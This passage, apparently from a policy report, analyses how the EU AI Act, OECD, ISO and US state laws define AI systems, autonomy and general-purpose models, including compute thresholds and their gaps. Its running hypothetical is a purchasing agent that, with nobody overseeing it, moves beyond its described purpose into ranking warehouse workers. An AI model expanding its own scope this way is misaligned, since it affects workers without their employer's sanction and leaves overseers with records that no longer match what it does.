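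The ISO entry for AI systems left open whether a system that learns a new objective after release is still an AI system. Under the OECD text it is, because learning new objectives is one of the reasons the OECD gave for changing the wording. The 2023 definition also makes the purchasing agent's dealings with other companies' agents easier to classify. If the purchasing agent gives those agents instructions, their input and immediate objectives both come from a machine, which the definition allows.

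The OECD gives the new verb, "infers", a broad meaning. A system infers when it computes an output by processing input through one or more models and their algorithms. The OECD's example is a neural network that classifies the object in a photograph from its pixels. Inference here means running a model, and the system need not reason in any richer sense or learn while it runs.

### The final wording of Article 3(1)

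The last round of negotiations on the Act took place from 6 to 8 December 2023, a few weeks after the OECD's decision. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) reports that the negotiators changed the definition to align it more closely with international work, "notably the OECD". They also told the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the definition.

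The EU and the OECD probably influenced each other. Parliament had adopted "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD approved the same words. The AI Act's negotiators then took inference and adaptiveness from the OECD.

The table compares the EU texts, with the final wording as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 12*. The marks show changes from the Commission's April 2021 proposal, with words dropped in a later text struck through and added words in bold.

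| Element | Commission, 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | software | ~~software~~ **a system** | ~~software~~ **a machine-based system** | ~~software~~ **a machine-based system** |
| Techniques | techniques and approaches listed in Annex I | ~~listed in Annex I~~ **machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based** approaches | ~~techniques and approaches listed in Annex I~~ | ~~techniques and approaches listed in Annex I~~ |
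| Autonomy | (none) | **designed to operate with elements of autonomy** | **designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy** | **designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy** |
| Change in use | (none) | (none) | (none) | **may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment** |
| Objectives | a given set of human-defined objectives | a given set of ~~human-defined~~ objectives | ~~a given set of human-defined~~ **explicit or implicit** objectives | ~~a given set of human-defined~~ **explicit or implicit** objectives |
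| Input | (none) | **machine and/or human-provided data and inputs** | (none) | **the input it receives** |
| Inference | (none) | **infers how to achieve** the objectives | (none) | **infers how to** generate outputs |
| Outputs | content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions | **system-generated** outputs such as content **(generative AI systems)**, predictions, recommendations or decisions | ~~content,~~ predictions, recommendations, or decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions |
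| Effect | influencing the environments they interact with | influencing the environments with which **the AI system** interacts | **that influence physical or virtual** environments ~~they interact with~~ | **that can influence physical or virtual** environments ~~they interact with~~ |

An edit to the recitals removed the last reference to humans defining the objectives. Parliament had written "explicit human-defined objectives", but Recital 12 of the final text, published by the Council of the EU, refers to "explicit defined objectives" without specifying who defines them.

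The negotiators kept a different sentence from Parliament's recital almost unchanged. It states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. ISO's vocabulary does not clearly make this distinction. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider describes in writing, while the objectives are what the system works towards. The purchasing agent's intended purpose is to buy goods, but its objective of low cost led it to rank warehouse workers, a use no one had described. The definition still covers the agent, but the Act's rules on risk determine whether a provider has to look for a difference between purpose and objective.

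Recital 12 also treats "infers" slightly more narrowly than the OECD's account does. Inference covers both obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from data, and it must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The recital keeps the Council draft's exclusion for systems based on rules that only people defined. This conflicts somewhat with its inclusion of systems that infer from "encoded knowledge", because human specialists often write that knowledge down as rules. The Commission later had to distinguish between these two kinds of system in its guidelines.

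### Two meanings of autonomy

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act defines autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. ISO/IEC 22989 defines automation in very similar words and reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own domain of use or goal without outside control or oversight.

The drafts of the recital differed slightly on autonomy. The Council of the EU's 2022 version defined it as the degree to which a system functions without human involvement. The European Parliament's version referred to independence from "human controls", which was a little closer to ISO's idea of a system that nobody controls. The final text replaced "controls" with "involvement". The OECD's memorandum also refers to human involvement, treating autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without it once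 humans have delegated that autonomy to the system.

The Act therefore sets a much lower threshold for autonomy than the ISO standard, which counts only level 6 systems as autonomous. A system at level 2 runs some sub-functions by itself, so it has some independence and probably counts as autonomous under the Act.

Under the ISO entry, a system that changes its goal under outside oversight is not autonomous, but under the Act a system can be both autonomous and closely supervised. The Act requires human oversight for every high-risk AI system, and a system that fully met this requirement could hardly be autonomous in the ISO sense.

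The Act also kept the phrase "operate with varying levels", which the OECD had dropped because it feared the phrase could describe one system whose autonomy rises and falls over time. Article 3(1) supports this reading even more strongly than the old OECD text, because it refers to "a machine-based system" in the singular. Taken to an extreme, the reading would exclude any product with a fixed level of autonomy. The legislators surely didn't mean that, and recital 12 uses the plural. But the reading suits agents well. A company might let an agent order paper clips freely but require approval for forklifts, then require approval for fewer purchases as it comes to trust the agent.

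Adaptiveness has less effect on whether the Act applies, since Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" exhibit it. Recital 12 describes it as self-learning that allows a system to change while in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's accumulated memory as adaptiveness. On that reading, the purchasing agent's notes on late suppliers qualify, although they are not continuous learning under ISO/IEC 22989.

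### The purchasing agent's compliance file

On its first day, the purchasing agent is autonomous under the AI Act because it places orders without approval. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it is fully automated but heteronomous because the company sets its goal. Both descriptions are correct. A company that sells such agents may well need one for the authorities and the other for customers whose contracts refer to ISO terms.

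An engineer who knows the ISO vocabulary might write "not autonomous" in an agent's technical documentation. A colleague checking the product against Article 3(1) could take this to mean that the agent cannot act without people, and wrongly conclude that the Act does not cover it. Conversely, if a lawyer writes "autonomous", a customer's safety team could conclude that the agent can change its own goals without oversight.

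Someone would probably catch these errors, since the agent's behaviour plainly contradicts them. A third error is harder to notice. The file might have described the agent as autonomous, in the Act's sense, since its release. If the agent starts to rank temporary workers some months later and nobody oversees the change, it has arguably moved from ISO level 5 to level 6. But it is still autonomous under the Act, so nobody has a reason to correct the entry, and the file doesn't show that the agent has moved from buying goods to managing people.

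The standards for the AI Act may not prevent the confusion. The 2025 draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, does not define autonomy. According to Nannini and colleagues, the coming risk management standard requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify characteristics relevant to risk. A provider who uses the wrong sense of "autonomy" would carry that mistake into the risk assessment.

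Nannini and colleagues avoid the problem with a footnote. They helpfully clarify that by "full autonomy" they mean ISO's level 5, but they assign a system that modifies its own domain of use or goals to "the domain of science fiction". That seems too quick, because either one is enough to meet the ISO definition. A machine that invents a new ultimate goal may be far-fetched, but the purchasing agent moved into a new domain of use with only a vague instruction and an inattentive manager.

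A company could avoid the word "autonomy" by recording separately which steps the agent takes without approval and who can change the tasks it works on. The first roughly matches the Act's meaning of autonomy, and the second roughly matches ISO's. Shift rankings would then require the company to update the second record, provided that someone reviews the file.

### Later texts that use the OECD wording

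The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its definition follows the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word, but says that outputs "may" influence environments, rather than "can". Like the OECD, it uses a separate sentence to say that systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness, which avoids the ambiguity that remains in the AI Act.

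South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, departs further from the model. It defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement, and an AI system as an AI-based system that infers outputs for given objectives, with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability. The Act does not require humans to have given the objectives, but it does not mention implicit objectives either. This leaves some doubt about whether the definition covers a system that acquires an objective in training, since it is unclear who "gave" that objective.

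The Korean law also combines two ways of defining AI. A 2019 study by Krafft and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues summarise, found that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers tend to compare it with human thinking. The law defines AI by comparison with human thinking, but defines an AI system by its technical function.

Colorado's AI law, as signed in May 2024, covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "for any explicit or implicit objective". The definition leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness. This probably changes little in practice, because almost any system that infers outputs from inputs also has the small degree of independence that the EU AI Act requires.

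### Is the definition too broad?

The breadth of the EU definition was disputed throughout the drafting. Sun and colleagues cite a history by Trincado Castán, who describes a debate between a broad version covering all AI techniques and some other software, and a narrow one limited to specific techniques. The final text lists no techniques, so in this respect the broad version prevailed.

Nannini and colleagues defend the result, arguing that legislators deliberately chose a definition based on function so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed. In their view, an AI agent meets every element of Article 3(1), from autonomy to influence on its environment. The OECD also argues that if governments share one definition, their rules can work together across borders.

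So far, events have supported the first argument. The negotiators agreed on the wording in December 2023, before companies widely used tool-calling agents, and it covers those agents without amendment. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU left the definition of an AI system unchanged when it revised the Act in July 2026. The 2021 list of techniques in Annex I might not have lasted as well, although much of it was broad enough to include the neural networks behind today's agents.

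Tomić and Štimac, whose work Sun and colleagues review, consider such a general definition too conceptual for effective regulation. They would add an operational test based on features that every AI system can be expected to have, namely decision models, data and an interface. Sun and colleagues conclude that the OECD's successive versions made existing ambiguities worse, and are particularly concerned about the boundary between a model and a system.

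Most elements of the definition in Article 3(1) also exclude little software. Autonomy requires only some independence, and adaptiveness is optional. Objectives may be implicit, so it is hard to think of useful software that has none. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers", a test that does not distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI.

Nannini and colleagues indirectly confirm this. They find that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. An agent's legal duties depend instead on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions mainly has to meet transparency rules, unless its work feeds into decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. Both are AI systems, so the definition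 doesn't distinguish between them.

This division of labour is defensible, since a law can use one broad term to set its scope and later provisions to sort risks, as the AI Act does. It also somewhat resembles Schuett's proposal to regulate particular sources of risk, because the Act lists high-risk uses. However, the Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, and their degree of autonomy does not decide the class. An AI purchasing agent that asks a manager to approve every order is in the same class as one that never asks for approval, if their providers describe the same use.

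## 2022 to 2026: General-purpose models become a separate regulated object

Classifying AI by intended purpose works only if the provider has a purpose in mind. The maker of a large language model often has no specific purpose, and its customers may build a recruitment tool, a medical chatbot and a purchasing agent on the same model. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the recruitment tool would have been high-risk, but the model inside it would have belonged to no class because its maker had not intended it for recruitment.

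The proposal therefore put the duties on a company that could hardly fulfil them. A small firm selling the recruitment tool would have had to examine training data it had never seen and answer for biases in a model it could not retrain. The company that trained the model could have done both, but the proposal gave it no duties.

### How the Council and Parliament filled the gap

Under an early Council draft from November 2021, releasing a "general purpose AI system" would not by itself have brought its provider under the Act. The Council reversed this in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position defined a general purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation, speech recognition or answering questions. If customers could use the system for a high-risk purpose, the provider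 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would work out later. Providers could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith.

The Council had kept intended purpose as the basis of the law and treated generality as one more purpose. The Commission's draft guidance on the high-risk class, published in May 2026, returns to a similar approach for systems. According to Mayer Brown's summary, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the guidance treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk.

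Parliament's amendments of June 2023 attached the duties to the model instead. They used the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford University had coined in 2021, and defined it as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The provider would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check the sources of its data, and document and register the model, regardless of how customers later used it.

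In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that foundation models should be governed by codes of conduct rather than binding rules. In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most capable. They chose the name "general-purpose AI model", combining the Council's "general-purpose" with Parliament's "model". Article 3(66) keeps the Council's earlier term, "general-purpose AI system", but redefines it as a system, such as ChatGPT, that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes.

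### Significant generality

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated by other companies into a variety of systems. The definition applies whether the provider offers the model for download or only through an online interface. It mentions self-supervision, which is training on data that contain their own answers, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The words "including where" introduce this mention, so a model trained in another way can also qualify. The definition excludes models in research and development before their release.

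The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model omits autonomy, objectives and adaptiveness, the terms that define an AI system. It sets no numerical threshold for how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must perform them to be competent. The Act also does not define "AI model". ISO/IEC 22989 has much the same test in its entry for general AI, but that entry describes whole systems and creates no obligations.

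As a rough guide, Recital 98 of the Act states that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and their developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale.

### The Commission's indicator of 10^23 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced this rough size with a measure of training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text.

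The Commission says in the guidelines that it chose compute because a list of required abilities would be unworkable, whereas compute combines model size and the amount of data in one figure that a provider can estimate fairly easily. It also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. The guidelines don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

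Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a working paper for the public consultation in spring 2025 had proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold, explaining in a footnote that the smaller models among its original examples had been trained by academic groups and non-profits only for research, and did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models, and possibly another 126, that meet the higher threshold.

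For many language models, providers can use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six arises because, for each token during training, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The table applies the formula to four models. The first two are real models that the Commission used as examples without naming them, and the last two use round numbers.

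| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | None |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^25 |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes 10^23 floating-point operations at about 1.1 billion parameters, which is close to the size in recital 98. With other amounts of data, the recital and the indicator can give different results. The 3.8-billion-parameter model fits the recital's description but is below the indicator's threshold, and the 600-million-parameter model passes the threshold but is too small for the recital. A company that could choose between the two texts would presumably rely on the one that excludes its model.

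The indicator is not decisive, however. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and a model that fails it can still be general-purpose if it turns out to be capable enough. The guidelines illustrate this mostly with models that are out:

- A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech passes the indicator, because it produces text. It is out because transcription is a narrow task.
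- Models of the same size that only read text aloud, or only compose songs from a description and lyrics, are out for the same reason.
- A model that only plays chess, or only simulates the weather, does not even pass the indicator, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text.
- A language model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP is probably in.

These cases are easy, but a model that writes only computer code is harder to classify, and the guidelines do not discuss one. Programming looks like a single task, but a program can book a flight, analyse an experiment or control a machine, so a model that writes good code can do many other things once something runs the code. A model that only steers a robot's limbs, by contrast, does not pass the indicator because it generates no language, even if it can cook, clean and sort parcels. It would count as general-purpose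 only under the exception for unusually capable models.

The European Commission's publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's July 2026 update dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in its introduction and to 28 April 2026 further down. These later dates could point to a revised text, but they are most likely mistakes, given the Commission's date and the unchanged 10^23 indicator in the firm's summary.

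### High-impact capabilities and the presumption at 10^25

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers that release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from much of the documentation. The Act adds a second class, models with "systemic risk", to which this exemption does not apply. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

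The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. A danger that mediocre models pose to the same degree as the best ones is therefore hard to call systemic, even if it could hurt many people.

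Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model in the table used 3.6 times that amount. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. Notification may therefore come before the model exists, which is an advantage of using compute over any test of the finished model's capabilities.

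The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must prove that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and it can submit benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

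The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the best models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. A company with a model just above the threshold can argue, a year after its competitors have released better ones, that its model is no longer among the most advanced. It may well be right, even though the model is no less dangerous than before. A defender of the relative test could reply that people understand last year's capabilities better than new ones and have had time to prepare for them. That is plausible for misuse that better defences can stop, such as some cyberattacks, but less so for help with a biological weapon.

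The drafters expected the threshold to change. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with benchmarks. The Commission can do both without a new law. Yet the figure was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus.

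### What training compute misses

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability, and companies have found several ways to build more capable models with less training compute.

One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Under the guidelines, the small model's provider must count the compute used to generate training data that are not publicly accessible, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the large model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens on which the 8-billion-parameter model trains. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Adding the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the small model's own training gives about 1.5 × 10^24. That is 15% of the threshold, although the large model it learned from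 is well above the threshold.

Whether this is a gap depends partly on who does the distilling. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mention distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A company that distills its own model may therefore still have a model with systemic risk. A competitor that collects the large model's answers and trains a small model on them has a new model with its own, much lower compute count. If the answers are publicly accessible, the competitor doesn't have to count the compute used to generate them.

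Training compute also depends on a model's design. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any given token. Training one with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute needed for the 400-billion-parameter model, even though the model is two and a half times as large. The guidelines limit the simple formula to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, so it does not apply directly to a mixture of experts.

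A model can also become more capable after training. Many current models do better when they reason for longer before answering, and an agent can do more with a browser, a database or other software. Recital 111 counts the compute for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning. That includes compute used to train a model to reason, but not compute the model uses to answer a question. The same model can therefore work for a few seconds on one customer's problem and ten hours on another's, with very different results, while its training compute stays the same.

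Finally, providers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

These problems make 10^25 a poor measure of danger, but removing it would not necessarily improve the Act. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but developers can train for them, and they work only once there is a model to test. Sun and colleagues describe one alternative for the lower threshold, a framework by Burden and colleagues that would judge generality from four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A regulator would have to test every candidate model for these abilities, whereas any company can estimate compute by multiplying three numbers. The guidelines leave open the possibility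 of using benchmarks later. Compute seems best suited to selecting models for closer examination, provided that someone can also examine the models it does not select.

### Designation, where autonomy and tools count

The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first of them, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute and the kinds of input and output. Others concern the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model.

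Point (e) of the annex covers benchmarks and evaluations of what a model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission writes in its answers to companies' questions about AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This is one of the few places in the Act where greater autonomy can lead to a stricter classification.

Designation could therefore close most of the gaps in the compute test. A small distilled model that runs for days with a dozen tools is a natural candidate, but someone must first notice the model and gather evidence about it. A model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP enters the class automatically, and its provider breaks the law if it doesn't notify the Commission. A model below that threshold enters only when the Commission informs its provider of the designation. Until then, the provider has no duty to assess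 systemic risk. After designation, it must wait at least six months before it can ask for a reassessment.

The criterion about tools is also odd, because a model on its own only takes in and puts out tokens. It gains access to a browser or an ordering system when a company connects it to one, and by then it is part of an AI system.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

According to recital 97, AI models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems. The Commission supervises the model's provider, while a national authority usually supervises the company that builds a system on the model. A company that puts its own model in its own product has the duties of both.

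Sun and colleagues found fewer definitions of AI models and related terms (43) than of AI systems (83), and the model definitions were less developed. Many describe a model only as part of a system, or as a representation of something else, such as the data or the laws of nature. The second description fits a weather model, but it is hard to say what a modern chatbot's model represents. Sun and colleagues propose that, for neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the structure that connects them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

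They illustrate the importance of the boundary with disputes from three countries:

- In China, a court convicted the developers of the chat app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the system's developers and not with the underlying model, because components of the app had drawn out the content.
- In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and allowed it to return after OpenAI told users more about its practices. The remedy changed the service, but the personal data may have remained in the model.
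- Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database built from people's photographs. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although differences in privacy law explain much of this.

In AlienChat the harm arose in the system, but in the Italian case the cause may have been in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not reach it. A clear boundary between model and system would help show which company can fix a problem. It would not settle who should pay for the harm, because a model's provider can often foresee what system builders will do.

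The proposed line works well for the purchasing agent. The model consists of its weights and architecture. The agent's notes on suppliers, the freight program it wrote and its permission to place orders all belong to the system. Nothing the agent has done in the warehouse has therefore changed the model, and the provider's documentation of it is as accurate as it was on the first day. If the warehouse company trained the model further on its own orders, it would change the model by altering its parameters. By the Commission's indicator, the company would become the provider of the modified model only if the training used more than a third of the original training compute.

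But this boundary can leave gaps in the assessment of systemic risk. If the agent runs on the model with 400 billion parameters, the model's provider must assess systemic risks for as long as the model is in use, and the EU's Code of Practice directs it to consider autonomous and agentic use. The provider may not know that this agent writes its own tools, though, because the warehouse company has the logs. If the company switches to the model with 8 billion parameters and the agent behaves just as before, no one has to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates the smaller model. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but whether a model has systemic risk depends first on the compute used to train it.

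### Compute and revenue in US state laws

American states have also made the model a regulated object, but with a higher compute threshold than the EU's and a second test for the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This is almost the same definition that the European Parliament proposed in 2023, before the EU dropped the term.

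The Californian law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. It thus uses the OECD's definition of a system to define a model, and does not separate the two as the EU does. This probably matters less than it would in Europe, because the law puts duties only on the developers of frontier models and does not need to distinguish them from the companies that build on their work.

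The law requires anyone who trains a frontier model to meet some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliated companies, must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed distillation more directly than anything in the EU's thresholds. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the revenue test. Illinois followed in July 2026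 with SB 315, which also selects developers by compute and revenue.

The thresholds lead to different results for the same model. The 400-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but it would need almost three times as much compute to be a frontier model in California. No Californian authority can designate it as one either. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

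The revenue test spares small companies the cost of a framework and is easy to check from their accounts, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's compute threshold, and would not have to publish a framework there until its revenue passed the state's revenue threshold. In the EU, which has no revenue test, the same start-up would have to notify the Commission before it finished training if it planned to release the model there.

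## 2023 to 2026: How the definitions sort real systems

The AI Act's definition of an AI system took effect on 2 February 2025, along with the first bans on particular practices, so from that day companies had to decide whether their software met the definition. That month the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it formally adopted in July. The guidelines split the definition, in Article 3(1), into seven elements. Like the guidelines on general-purpose models, they do not bind the courts.

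| Element | The Commission's reading | Software it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software that computes, including quantum computers and even biological systems | Practically none |
| Autonomy | Some independence from people; a program that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it works out the output itself | Software that people operate entirely by hand |
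| Adaptiveness | Optional | None |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Practically none |
| Inference | The developers built the system with machine learning or with methods based on logic and knowledge | Software that follows fixed human rules, and some simple uses of statistics and machine learning |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Little, since ordinary software produces these too |
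| Influence on an environment | Effects on physical objects or on digital spaces such as data flows | Purely passive systems |

A system does not need to show all seven elements throughout its life. The Commission separates a building phase from a use phase, and an element may appear in only one of them. This helps explain why adaptiveness is optional. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so a definition that required learning in use would exclude most machine learning products. It would also let a company escape the Act by switching the learning off.

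The Commission calls the ability to infer an "indispensable condition" for an AI system. In the use phase, inference means producing an output from an input, which a pocket calculator also does. The guidelines therefore rely mainly on which techniques developers used to build the system. The qualifying techniques are machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems and search and optimisation methods. The guidelines thus restore, as guidance, much of the list of techniques that was deleted from the 2021 proposal.

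The European Commission also says that its reading does not contradict ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as drawing conclusions from known premises. But a note in the standard allows a premise to be a rule, and software that applies fixed rules also draws conclusions from them. An engineer who relied on the ISO definition could therefore classify as AI a program that the Commission excludes.

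### Four groups of excluded software

The guidelines describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition, even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

- Basic data processing follows explicit instructions. Examples include a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending what to sell.
- Systems that improve established optimisation methods include machine learning models that speed up a physics simulation by approximating how clouds or turbulence behave.
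- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula.
- Simple prediction systems do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

According to the law firm Linklaters, the guidelines should give makers of traditional software some assurance that the Act is not aimed at them. That seems right for spreadsheets and dashboards. The exclusion of the other groups is less clear, because the Commission's general reason for it is their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This sounds much like adaptiveness, which the same guidelines treat as optional.

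### Two forecasts with similar mathematics

The guidelines exclude a system that uses machine learning to predict traffic on a satellite network and to divide power and bandwidth accordingly. They include one that uses machine learning to predict how much energy consumers will use, based on smart meters, weather forecasts and consumers' behaviour. Both could work in the same way. The developers collect past cases, each with some inputs *x* (the hour, the region, the weather) and the demand *y* that followed. They then choose the model's parameters *w* to make its total squared error as small as possible:

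total error = Σ (*y* − *f*(*x*; *w*))²

Here *f*(*x*; *w*) is the model's forecast for a case, and the sum runs over all past cases. To forecast a new hour, the model applies the same function to the new inputs.

The European Commission gives two reasons for excluding the satellite system. It performs about as well as established methods, and its adjustments improve computational performance rather than the way it makes decisions. The energy system, by contrast, finds complex correlations that make its predictions more accurate. Neither reason concerns harm, and the excluded system looks, if anything, more dangerous. It acts on its forecast, and a bad forecast could leave a region without a connection during an emergency. The energy system, as the guidelines describe it, only produces an estimate.

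Credit scoring is a more worrying case. Lenders have long used logistic regression to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression as established methods. It is unclear whether the Commission meant to exclude regression itself or only software that makes it faster. The Commission also suggests that many years of established use can indicate basic data processing, and a bank could argue that its scoring formula fits that description. A court would probably hesitate to accept this argument, because the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but the wording gives it some support.

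The exclusion for simple prediction also has an odd result. It covers any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this wording would exclude a neural network that screens job applicants from the Act if it performed no better than such a rule. The Commission's own examples are harmless baselines, which suggests that it did not intend to exclude systems like this.

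The guidelines also draw an uneven boundary for software that does not learn from data. They exclude the chess program, although looking ahead through moves is a search method and they list search methods among the AI techniques. They include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, but a later paragraph refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ.

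If the definition is broad, the lists of banned and high-risk uses can still separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, and the provider of a harmless forecasting system has almost nothing to do. This is a weaker defence of the definition's exclusions, because the high-risk list cannot cover a harmful forecasting system that the definition leaves out.

### What researchers and policymakers call AI

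In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers whether each of six technologies was based on AI, without defining the term. The share who at least somewhat agreed was 93% for the voice assistant Siri, 80% for automated licence plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11% for an infrared camera and zero for binoculars. In earlier work on surveillance in city government, some of the same authors had found that municipal employees did not regard licence plate readers or the photo software as AI. If a city passed a law on "AI" without defining it, its staff might therefore leave out systems that most AI researchers would include.

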